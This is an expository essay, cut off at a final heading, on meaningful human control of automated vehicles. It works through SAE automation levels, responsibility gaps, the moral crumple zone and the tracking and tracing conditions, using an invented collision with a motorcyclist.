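# Meaningful human control of automated vehicles and responsibility for what they do

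## Levels of automation and kinds of responsibility

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle for a sustained period. It ranges from cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead to driverless taxis. Some cars between these extremes steer, accelerate and brake while a human watches the road and remains the legal driver. When one of these cars crashes, it is often unclear whether the human had enough control to be held responsible for the result. Philosophers and engineers say that people have "meaningful human control" of a system when their control is good enough to justify holding them responsible for what it does.

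In an invented case, a car is travelling along a rural road at 80 km/h while its assistance system handles the steering and speed. The system fails to detect a motorcyclist and steers towards him, giving no audible or visible warning. The person in the driver's seat, who is legally the driver, turns the wheel too late, and the collision badly injures the motorcyclist.

George, Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology staged a similar situation in a driving simulator for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). They programmed a car to follow a path that cut across a motorcyclist's. They warned the 24 participants beforehand that the automation might cause collisions and told them to intervene when it behaved unsafely. Owner's manuals for real cars contain much the same instruction.

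### Who does what at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines a "dynamic driving task", which consists mainly of steering and controlling speed, watching for, recognising and responding to objects and events on the road, and planning manoeuvres, such as when to overtake or change lanes. The task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. A system's level depends on how the system and the human share this task, and on who has to step in when the system cannot continue.

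| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Planning manoeuvres | Who must step in when the system fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Human | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Human does one, system the other | Human | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Human (the system detects some things) | Human | Human, at once | Set conditions |
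| 3: conditional automation | System | System | System | Human, on request or after an obvious vehicle fault | Set conditions |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. One system might be designed for motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another for a few mapped districts of a city. Manufacturers design Level 3 and Level 4 systems to check these limits and to refuse to engage outside them. SAE International does not expect this of Level 2 systems. In the invented case, the rural road may be outside the system's domain, and the system may have switched on anyway.

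For responsibility, the biggest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system, meaning that it performs the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 2 system can recognise only some of what happens on the road, and the supervising driver has to recognise the rest. The motorcyclist may be one of the things this system could not recognise. SAE International does not count such a momentary lapse as a "system failure" at Level 2 if it stems from a limit of the design and the system otherwise keeps working. On that reading, the car steered into the motorcycle and injured its rider because the driver did not make up for the system's limits, not because anything in the car broke.

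The broader term "silent failure" fits the case better. It covers any system error that occurs without warning, so the human must notice it unaided. George and colleagues use the term for their case of the missed motorcyclist.

At Level 3 the human may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume driving. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after giving it. SAE International compares the person in the seat to someone who notices a fire alarm without having been listening for one. That person must also react to a fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. But a takeover request depends on the system detecting its own trouble. If a Level 3 car never registers the motorcyclist in front of it, it will make no request, and the person in the driver's seat may have been looking away, as Level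 3 allows.

A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over. When it cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means it brings the car to a safe stop without human help. The car might pull on to the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or it might stop in its lane. Some Level 3 cars can do this in some circumstances, but a Level 4 system must be able to do it whenever necessary. The people inside are therefore passengers, even if one of them is sitting behind a steering wheel.

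An automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so a single car may offer Level 2 assistance on the motorway and Level 4 parking in a garage. Manufacturers assign the level themselves according to what they designed the feature to do, so a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it ready to brake. SAE International accepts that no set of tests could settle a feature's level conclusively.

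A person's role also does not change when they perform it badly. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the one expected to take over. SAE International presents these roles as technical descriptions and makes no claim about the law. Its table shows what people are expected to do at each level, but not whether they are able to do it.

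### Five senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous. After each automated drive, George and colleagues asked participants to rate how responsible they had felt for the driving task on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers knew that the word could mean behaving responsibly, holding a role or having caused an outcome. They asked a single rating question because several might have confused participants, and left the different meanings to open questions at the end. Arguments about crashes need finer distinctions, and five senses of the word cover most of what people dispute.

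Responsibility sometimes means only that someone or something caused an event, which doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. In the invented case, the system's steering caused the collision, much as ice on a road can cause one. Earlier causes include the engineers' work in building and testing the detection software and the driver's decision to switch the system on. The driver's last contribution was failing to correct the steering in time.

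Writing about machines that learn, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be blamed for a bad outcome only if they had some ability to predict and control it. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues take up this point in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022). A driver who was reading messages on a phone seems to deserve some blame, while one who was watching the road and had a second or so to react may deserve none. Staff at the manufacturer seem more blameworthy than either driver if they knew from testing that the system missed motorcycles and released it unchanged.

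Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it may exist without moral blame. An injured rider has hospital bills and lost wages no matter who was careless. Depending on the country, the driver, the owner's insurer or the manufacturer may have to pay.

Criminal guilt exposes a person to punishment, and the state has to prove it. In the invented case, a prosecutor would typically have to show that the driving fell below the legal standard, which an insurer's payment to the rider does not establish. Because most traffic offences apply to drivers, the person at the wheel is the obvious defendant, even if engineers made the more serious mistake years earlier.

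The remaining sense of responsibility is forward-looking. A person can have a duty to prevent harm even on journeys where none occurs. The driver had a duty to watch the road and correct the car. The manufacturer had a duty to test the system against motorcycles and to tell buyers plainly what it fails to detect, and the regulator had a duty to check such cars before they went on sale. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call this "active responsibility", and they say a gap in it arises when people lack the capacity to meet their obligations. They also list two forms of accountability, which concern whether a person can understand and explain what a system did, either to other people or, for public officials, before a public forum.

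The driver is responsible in some of the five senses of responsibility, but not clearly in all of them. The driver had a duty to prevent the collision, was one of its causes by failing to correct the car in time, and may owe compensation. Blame and guilt remain open because the case description does not specify where the driver was looking or how much time there was. Having had to watch the road makes the driver to blame for hitting the motorcyclist only if the driver could have prevented the collision, a condition people easily overlook.

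### What is on the road in late 2026

Cars like the one in the invented case are now common. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions, according to an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology cited in Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). The share among all cars in use must be lower, since older cars are still on the road. The same official said that 34.2 percent of models offered "Navigate on Autopilot", more ambitious assistance that follows a route from the navigation system. Legally, these are still ordinary cars with ordinary drivers, and a draft revision of China's traffic law would keep it that way, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

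As driver assistance improves, people stretch the level labels to describe it. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviews a system labelled "Level 2++". SAE International rules out fractional and qualified levels because they blur the division of roles that the levels exist to mark. The person at the wheel of a Level 2 system is a supervising driver, whatever qualifier is added to the label.

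Level 3 is rare and becoming rarer in Germany. BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues, according to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes has also stepped back for now.

China is slowly moving the other way. Its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Since January, a pilot fleet of one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, has driven on designated routes, including the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway. By 16 October it had covered more than 150,000 km, according to Xinhua, or roughly what ten private cars drive in a year. Other companies are still testing. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) describes road tests in Hefei,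 with technical readiness planned for 2027, and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports a similar permit for the Chinese carmaker in early December.

Level 4 has grown faster, mostly as taxis that companies own and run. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). By September its service had reached 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cited state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, and found that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. If one of those empty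 cars hits a motorcyclist, there is nobody in the driver's seat to suspect.

Level 5 has no cars in it yet. A taxi that works only in certain cities is Level 4 however well it drives there.

### Formal control and the power to prevent harm

SAE International advises against saying that a driver "has control" because "control" has too many technical, legal and everyday meanings. Saying that a driver lacks control can also wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. The driver in the invented case still had plenty of authority. A Level 2 system must disengage immediately when the driver asks it to, and this driver could have turned the wheel or pressed the brake at any moment of the journey.

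The driver had little time to react. At 80 km/h a car covers about 22 metres every second. If the car began to turn towards the motorcycle a second and a half before contact, the driver had about 33 metres in which to see that it was going the wrong way, realise that the system was not about to correct itself, and steer. A person driving an ordinary car does not have to detect a system's error first. A Level 3 user who gets a takeover request has several seconds to respond, whereas a Level 2 system can fail without warning. Even good drivers glance away to read a sign or adjust the heating, which SAE International treats as compatible with competent driving, and long uneventful supervision reduces their attention further.

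Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that people can stay "in-the-loop", or legally liable, when they can no longer effectively steer a system in the direction they want. Most new cars in the world's largest car market now have Level 2 functions, so a great many people are in that position every day. How can a person have formal control of a car and yet be unable to prevent the harm it does? What would have to be true of the car, the driver and the rules for it to be fair to hold that person responsible?

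## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed for unforeseen behaviour

The driver in the invented case had about a second and a half to stop the car from hitting the motorcyclist. If hardly anyone could have managed that, blaming the driver seems unfair, and the next candidates for blame are the engineers who built the detection software and the company that sold it. They may answer, truthfully, that they did not know the car would do this. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, everyone involved can sometimes give that answer. The result is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no one can properly be held responsible for it.

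### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias begins with the ordinary rule for machines. While a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator answers for the consequences, and when it does something else, the manufacturer does. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame goes to whoever made it. An operating manual (or, for candles, common knowledge) tells people what the machine will do and so puts them in control of it. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. His reasoning comes to four steps:

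1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The people who build a learning system cannot fully predict or check what it will do, and the people who use it often cannot supervise it effectively.
3. So learning systems cause some harm that nobody could sufficiently foresee or control.
4. So nobody deserves blame for that harm.

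Most of Matthias's evidence concerns what programmers can know. A programmer who writes out every instruction can inspect the program and find the mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can inspect in the same way, so its makers can only run test cases and check the output. Some systems also go on learning by trial and error after delivery, which necessarily involves making mistakes. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a child. Users are often no better able to supervise a machine, since it may have more information than they do or act too fast for them to follow. Giving up such machines would avoid the gap, but he does not think that is realistic.

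### The driver, the engineers and the company

Suppose the engineers trained the car's detection network on recorded images and fixed its weights before sale. Unlike the robot pet, the car cannot learn new behaviour on the road, but the engineers still cannot tell from the weights which motorcycles it will fail to detect.

The argument applies best to an attentive driver who had too little time to react. A driver cannot learn from a general warning in the manual which bend or which motorcycle the system will mishandle. But a driver who chose to read messages, or who switched the system on despite knowing that it was not meant for rural roads, understood and controlled that choice, and made it before the last second and a half.

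The engineers could not have predicted this particular collision either, but by testing the software they could have learned that it misses some motorcycles, and roughly how many. Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote and rejects it. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors, and so "not a useful answer" to the question of responsibility. He seems to dismiss the reply too quickly. People blame drunk drivers who had no idea whom they would hit, because those drivers knew they were making a crash more likely. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, makes a similar point about equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who knows that it is dangerous and unpredictable, and chooses to use it, can sensibly be responsible for the harm it does.

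The company had more control than either the driver or the engineers. It chose when to release the system, on which roads it would engage and what to tell buyers. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but in the motorcyclist's case it is close to the main point. In a paper on autonomous weapons for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), Miller argues that authorities who deploy a weapon knowing that its effects are unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, even if the law has a gap. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility.

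To be fairly blamed for a harm, a person must therefore have been able to foresee that kind of harm, but not when or where it would happen. Matthias's argument then covers fewer cases than he wanted, but it still covers some. In some of these, careful testing might have failed to reveal the flaw, perhaps because the software misses a motorcycle only under a rare combination of low sun and wet road. In others, the company might have known the failure rate and been right to accept it.

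### How much failure is acceptable

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss acceptable failure and reject the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody would be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unjustly. They argue that adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow, even though a child is nearly competent. They also argue that it is negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and leave the learner to drive alone. A company that sells a car that can nearly drive itself is in a similar position, though it can point out that it left a supervising driver in the seat.

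Simpson and Müller think that some deaths are nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to what they call a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have, given the cost of building it, the damage if it failed, and who would bear each. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls after rain that comes once in 300 years, and the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

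Some products have to be judged by statistics rather than a single inspection. Simpson and Müller imagine a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets that limit. Its makers are responsible for the harm, because they sell something they know can be dangerous, but they may not deserve blame. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness" gap. They deny the gap that worried Sparrow but accept this milder one, which they regard as a familiar drawback of engineering.

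On this view, one injured motorcyclist is not enough to show whether anyone deserves blame. That also depends on how often the system misses motorcycles and what limit should have been set on such failures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume the point in dispute, that there is a fair standard of care for artificial intelligence as there is for bridges. Simpson and Müller want the rate of failure to be as low as the technology allows, which makes the standard look like a matter for engineers. But engineers may honestly believe that they did enough, and a well-informed public may disagree. Courts have faced the same problem with doctors, and in negligence cases they have become less willing to let professional opinion settle what counts as reasonable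 care.

A limit on the average failure rate would not be enough either. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss the worry that self-driving cars might save 20,000 people a year and kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. They reply that the moral question turns on each person's risk beforehand, not on who turns out to be a victim. A modern windscreen is in the interest of everyone in the car, even if it occasionally delays a rescue and someone dies. But they add the condition that the risk must not go up for any identifiable group. Motorcyclists could be such a group. A system that prevents many collisions between cars, but fails to notice motorcycles more often than human drivers do, would improve the overall figures while making riders less safe. It would also be hard to defend on Simpson and Müller's view, because they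 ask whether a technology redistributes risk fairly. If the company knew of the pattern and sold the car regardless, it could not excuse itself by citing the average failure rate.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues also count the philosopher Daniel Tigard among the sceptics. In 2020 Tigard argued that technology creates no responsibility gap, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to adapt to new machines. Perhaps they are flexible enough that people will usually find someone to explain a crash or put things right, but that does not mean this person deserves blame.

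### Shared risk and human direction

Two further arguments for holding people responsible do not depend on anyone having foreseen the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that users of fully automated cars could have a duty to watch the road and intervene, as long as this reduces accidents and users have a real chance of fulfilling it. They doubt that these conditions will last. Cars in Germany had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, or roughly one per century of driving for a typical private car. Few people could stay alert for an event that rare. If drivers generally cannot intervene in time, a state that condemns one of them for a death caused by inattention is making a false public statement about that person, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call defamation. They have in mind cars at least as safe as an average driver, but the objection applies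 equally to a supervising driver who had no real chance to prevent a silent failure.

Their alternative is to hold users responsible only for the risk they take. Everyone who travels in an automated car exposes other people to much the same danger, and the person whose car hits someone is just unlucky. Putting the whole burden on that person would be unfair, so all users should share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly based on distance travelled. Manufacturers would still answer for defects they knew about and thought too expensive to fix. This is a persuasive way to share costs, but it was never meant to assign blame and does not settle who should have found the motorcycle problem.

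Nyholm thinks that talk of gaps starts from a mistaken picture, in which the car acts alone. The passenger chooses the destination, engineers and lawmakers decide how the car should drive, and some human can stop or change it. He therefore describes automated driving as a collaboration in which humans direct and the machine does most of the work. His comparison is a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun while an adult plans and supervises. The adult is responsible, even though the child does most of the work. (If a car is too simple to collaborate with anyone, it is a tool, and people are responsible for how they use tools too.)

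Nyholm uses two crashes from 2016 to show how difficult it is to say which humans are responsible. After one of its test cars hit a bus in February, Google accepted "some responsibility". In May a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car, and Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, depending on whether a person in the car actively supervises it or its makers monitor and update it. He suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences shape its driving, who is best placed to observe its behaviour, and who broadly understands how it works.

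In the invented case, the answers point to both the driver and the company. The driver was supposed to supervise the car and had the authority to stop it. The company determined the car's driving style, understood the software better and could compare thousands of journeys. Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. His version of the Tesla case also includes a human who would take over if necessary, which is what people dispute after a silent failure. He has a good reply to the claim that the car's independence excuses everybody, but he has not shown that somebody deserves blame for each crash. He accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people completely lost control of their machines.

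### The wish to punish and the moral crumple zone

People may want to punish someone even when no one deserves it. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that this will happen more often as robots take over more activities. When somebody suffers harm, people tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer. Robots will cause more of the harm, but they lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will often not deserve it either, because they will not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

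Danaher's standard for punishment is stricter than the usual standard for blame. An engineer who carelessly left motorcycles at dusk out of a test might deserve criticism, but for Danaher negligence alone does not deserve retribution. It is even harder to find someone who deserves retribution in a large team, since each member may have contributed only a little.

Danaher largely agrees with the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, and so nothing is missing. The gap he describes is between what people want and what would be just. He thinks it matters because people may respond by losing trust in the law or picking a scapegoat, though they might also become more open to a less retributive justice system. He considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are for their troops, but warns that this can go wrong. After the Second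 World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes committed by his soldiers, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they had done.

It is uncertain how often the makers will be innocent. Danaher may overestimate it, because a company can know that its software sometimes fails to detect motorcycles without knowing when it will fail. Scapegoating is a danger either way, because people can punish an innocent person whether or not someone else is to blame.

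The person in the driver's seat is an obvious candidate for blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system they had little power to control, which protects the system and the people behind it. This error is the opposite of a responsibility gap, because people blame someone who lacked control instead of finding no one to blame. But a supervising driver who ignored the road for half a minute may deserve the blame.

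The two errors can also occur together. A court might convict the attentive but helpless driver in the motorcyclist case while managers who knew about the flaw never have to explain themselves. If the driver had to answer for everything, someone would be blamed for every crash, whether or not they deserved it.

### Four gaps and the limits of compensation

So far the dispute has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, and that these gaps can arise in ordinary organisations even when no learning machine is involved.

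A culpability gap is the absence of anyone to blame. One example is a road crash that people could together have avoided, but that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The driver might have had too little time to react, while the software supplier met its specification, the carmaker relied on the supplier, and the licensing agency had never considered how people learn to supervise automation. Each has an excuse, but their combined actions injured a motorcyclist. Political theorists called this "the problem of many hands" long before automated vehicles existed.

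A moral accountability gap arises if nobody can properly explain to the motorcyclist why the car turned towards him. The driver does not know, and the engineers can say only that the network failed to recognise a motorcycle. More explainable software might help the engineers explain it better afterwards, but it would not have helped the driver see the danger in time.

A public accountability gap would arise if, for example, a vehicle authority approved the car based on confidential test results that its own staff could not interpret. If a parliamentary committee then asked why riders were not better protected, the officials would be unable to answer.

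An active responsibility gap can exist before anyone is hurt, because people may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A product manager might believe that watching for motorcycles is only the driver's job. A driver might accept the duty but never have learned how the system fails.

Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are relatively easy to fill, for instance with social insurance or strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault. Suppose such a scheme compensates the motorcyclist in full. If nobody did anything wrong, that and an explanation may be all he can fairly demand. But if a manager knew about the flaw and sold the car anyway, the payment does not make the manager less blameworthy.

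Liability also does not reliably prevent the next crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that rich companies can treat compensation as an affordable expense, and that liability rules do not reach risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm. A team that releases an untested update pays nothing if no harm follows. They add that public criticism and political pressure sometimes influence companies more than fines do, and that professionals must understand their duties and be able and willing to fulfil them, because no state can check everything they do. They favour designing cars, organisations and rules together for meaningful human control, so that the whole system responds to the relevant people's reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

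## Meaningful human control and its two conditions

### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The idea was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the phrase, but they have never agreed on what it means.

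One dispute was about how close the human has to be. Some critics of autonomous weapons wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Others thought that commanders could keep control by following NATO's planning procedures, even if nobody was involved at the moment of firing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree that a person can control something from far away, but doubt that official procedures are enough if the commander does not understand the weapon. Being close is not enough either, because someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is present and helps cause the result, but has too little information to decide anything.

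The conditions for meaningful human control draw on a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Their theory sets two conditions on the process that leads a person to act, which they call a mechanism. First, the mechanism must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances it leads the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them. A man with agoraphobia may fail this condition because he sees that he ought to go outside and help someone but cannot leave the house. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. People make a mechanism their own by accepting that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for it. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

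Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking and ownership into one called tracing, and they consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. So tracking depends on what a system would do in other situations as well as on what it did in this one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers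 only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it was tracking snow and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The car in the invented case has to track both facts and reasons. The motorcyclist's presence gave everyone concerned an overwhelming reason to keep the car away from him, but the car steered as it would have on an empty road. But a single miss does not prove that the system fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for software that works with probabilities, and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. A car that misses one motorcycle in ten million might meet the condition, while one that misses most motorcycles on bends would fail it on roads with bends, however well it drives elsewhere.

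Researchers can test for tracking by observing a system's behaviour, without looking inside the software. *CARE-Drive* (2026) does this for driving models that process images and language, by checking whether their decisions change in response to explicit human reasons.

The "system" includes not only the car but also the driver, the road, the signs and the traffic rules, so people can improve tracking without changing the software. An authority could give automated cars their own lanes, where they would never meet a cyclist. A mediocre detector could also be acceptable if the driver were alert and had time to correct it. In the invented case, the driver had too little time to make up for what the detector missed.

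### Tracing

The tracing condition concerns people's understanding. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one person must meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them or react morally in other ways to what it does.

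Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for drunk drivers, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to the choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people. A pilot ought to check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he may have to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he was later powerless to avoid. But he has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if they fail him, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to provide a system that users can reasonably check.

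Suppose the engineers in the motorcyclist's case know their software misses some motorcycles, but think the driver is entirely responsible for catching those errors. The driver accepts that responsibility but believes the car can detect motorcycles. Together they understand everything that tracing requires, but no single person does, so the condition fails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe carmakers who create this situation by having drivers accept terms and conditions. Accepting the terms may make drivers aware that they are responsible, but it does not teach them which motorcycles the car will miss.

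The result changes if a safety manager has read the test reports and knows that injured riders could rightly blame her for releasing the software. The tracing condition is then met, but the tracking condition is not, so the car is still not under meaningful human control. The manager can be to blame for that lack of control because she put the car on the road knowing what it would miss.

A system can also meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing, so it is under meaningful human control. They regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

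### The scale of reasons

People can have many reasons for one movement of a car. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to be in bed early and to do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what the system does. "Proximal" reasons are simple and usually come just before the movement. "Distal" reasons are more complex and further removed from it, and they take effect only through more proximal ones. Applied to the motorcyclist's case, the scale looks roughly like this:

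| Position on the scale | Reason | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Most distal | Road users must not endanger one another | Society and lawmakers |
| Distal | Get home safely this evening | The driver |
| Proximal | Stay in this lane through the bend | The driver |
| Most proximal | Turn the wheel slightly to the left | The driver |

The lower rows come from the psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think Michon's model makes control too easy to achieve, because a person could count as in control merely by choosing the destination. They add the norms and values of other people, which the driver may not share.

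They use the scale to analyse the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car responded well to the driver's most proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It did not respond to his more distal wish to arrive alive, because it failed to detect the lorry and did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored repeated warnings to stay ready. He had left the car to carry out his plan, which it could not do reliably.

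Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control. A driver holding the wheel of a Level 2 car may have less of it than people have over a well-designed driverless car. If a driverless taxi reliably keeps clear of motorcycles, and the engineers and officials behind it understand its limits and accept responsibility for it, then the taxi follows human reasons more faithfully than a car whose driver cannot correct it in time. But this depends on the automation being good. A driverless taxi with the same blind spot for motorcycles would be worse than the car in the invented case, because nobody on board could try to correct it.

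Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules as an example of how a car could choose when reasons conflict. The car responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it responds to the most proximal of the reasons that remain. They illustrate the rules with two drivers on a foggy night. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and steers by hand. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane, and her car swerves around it because she wants to get home safely more than she wants to go straight ahead. John sees the same wreck and tries to speed past it. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the duty to rescue ranks above his plan to go home.

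Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend that ranking, and say that other policies could give drivers more freedom. The example is still worrying, because a car can act only on conflicts it detects. Suppose the driver in the invented case had swerved across a solid line to save a motorcyclist whom the car had not detected. A car built on these rules might have resisted the swerve as a breach of traffic law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also say that a system's responsiveness can come from the people in it as well as from software. That seems a good reason to let a driver overrule the car in an emergency.

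### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to design a car from on their own, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe four properties that designers can work towards. One of their examples is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver must supervise it constantly, but the car does not monitor whether the driver is doing so.

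The car should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system can work. The moral version adds where it ought to work and which reasons it should respect there. A rural road could be inside a car's technical domain because its lane markings are clear, but outside its moral domain because the car puts motorcyclists at too much risk there. The relevant reasons might include preventing crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and these can conflict. Designers can enforce some limits with software, for example by fencing off areas on a digital map. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to keep deciding where the system is acceptable and whether to use it at all.

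The human and the machine also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A car can become dangerous if its driver thinks the automation is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. The mismatch may be less obvious in the motorcyclist's case, where the driver expects the car to notice motorcycles but the designers have built the software on the assumption that the driver is watching for them. Better training could correct the driver's understanding of the car, and a camera facing the driver could give the software more accurate information about what the driver is doing.

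A person's ability and authority should match their responsibility. Under this rule, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his colleagues, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The driver in the invented case had authority over the steering and legal responsibility for the driving, but very little ability to prevent the collision. A designer could give the driver more time, or a lawmaker could reduce the driver's responsibility. If neither does so, the driver ends up in the moral crumple zone.

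Finally, explicit links should connect what the car does to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should be aware of their responsibility when they make it, and an investigator should later be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. After the collision, an investigator should be able to find out who approved the software for rural roads and what they knew about motorcycles. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which did not require anyone to keep records, but they think nobody could check whether tracing holds without such links.

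They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. A car that lacks any of them completely is not under meaningful human control. They do not say how much of each is enough, because that depends on the context.

### Whose reasons count

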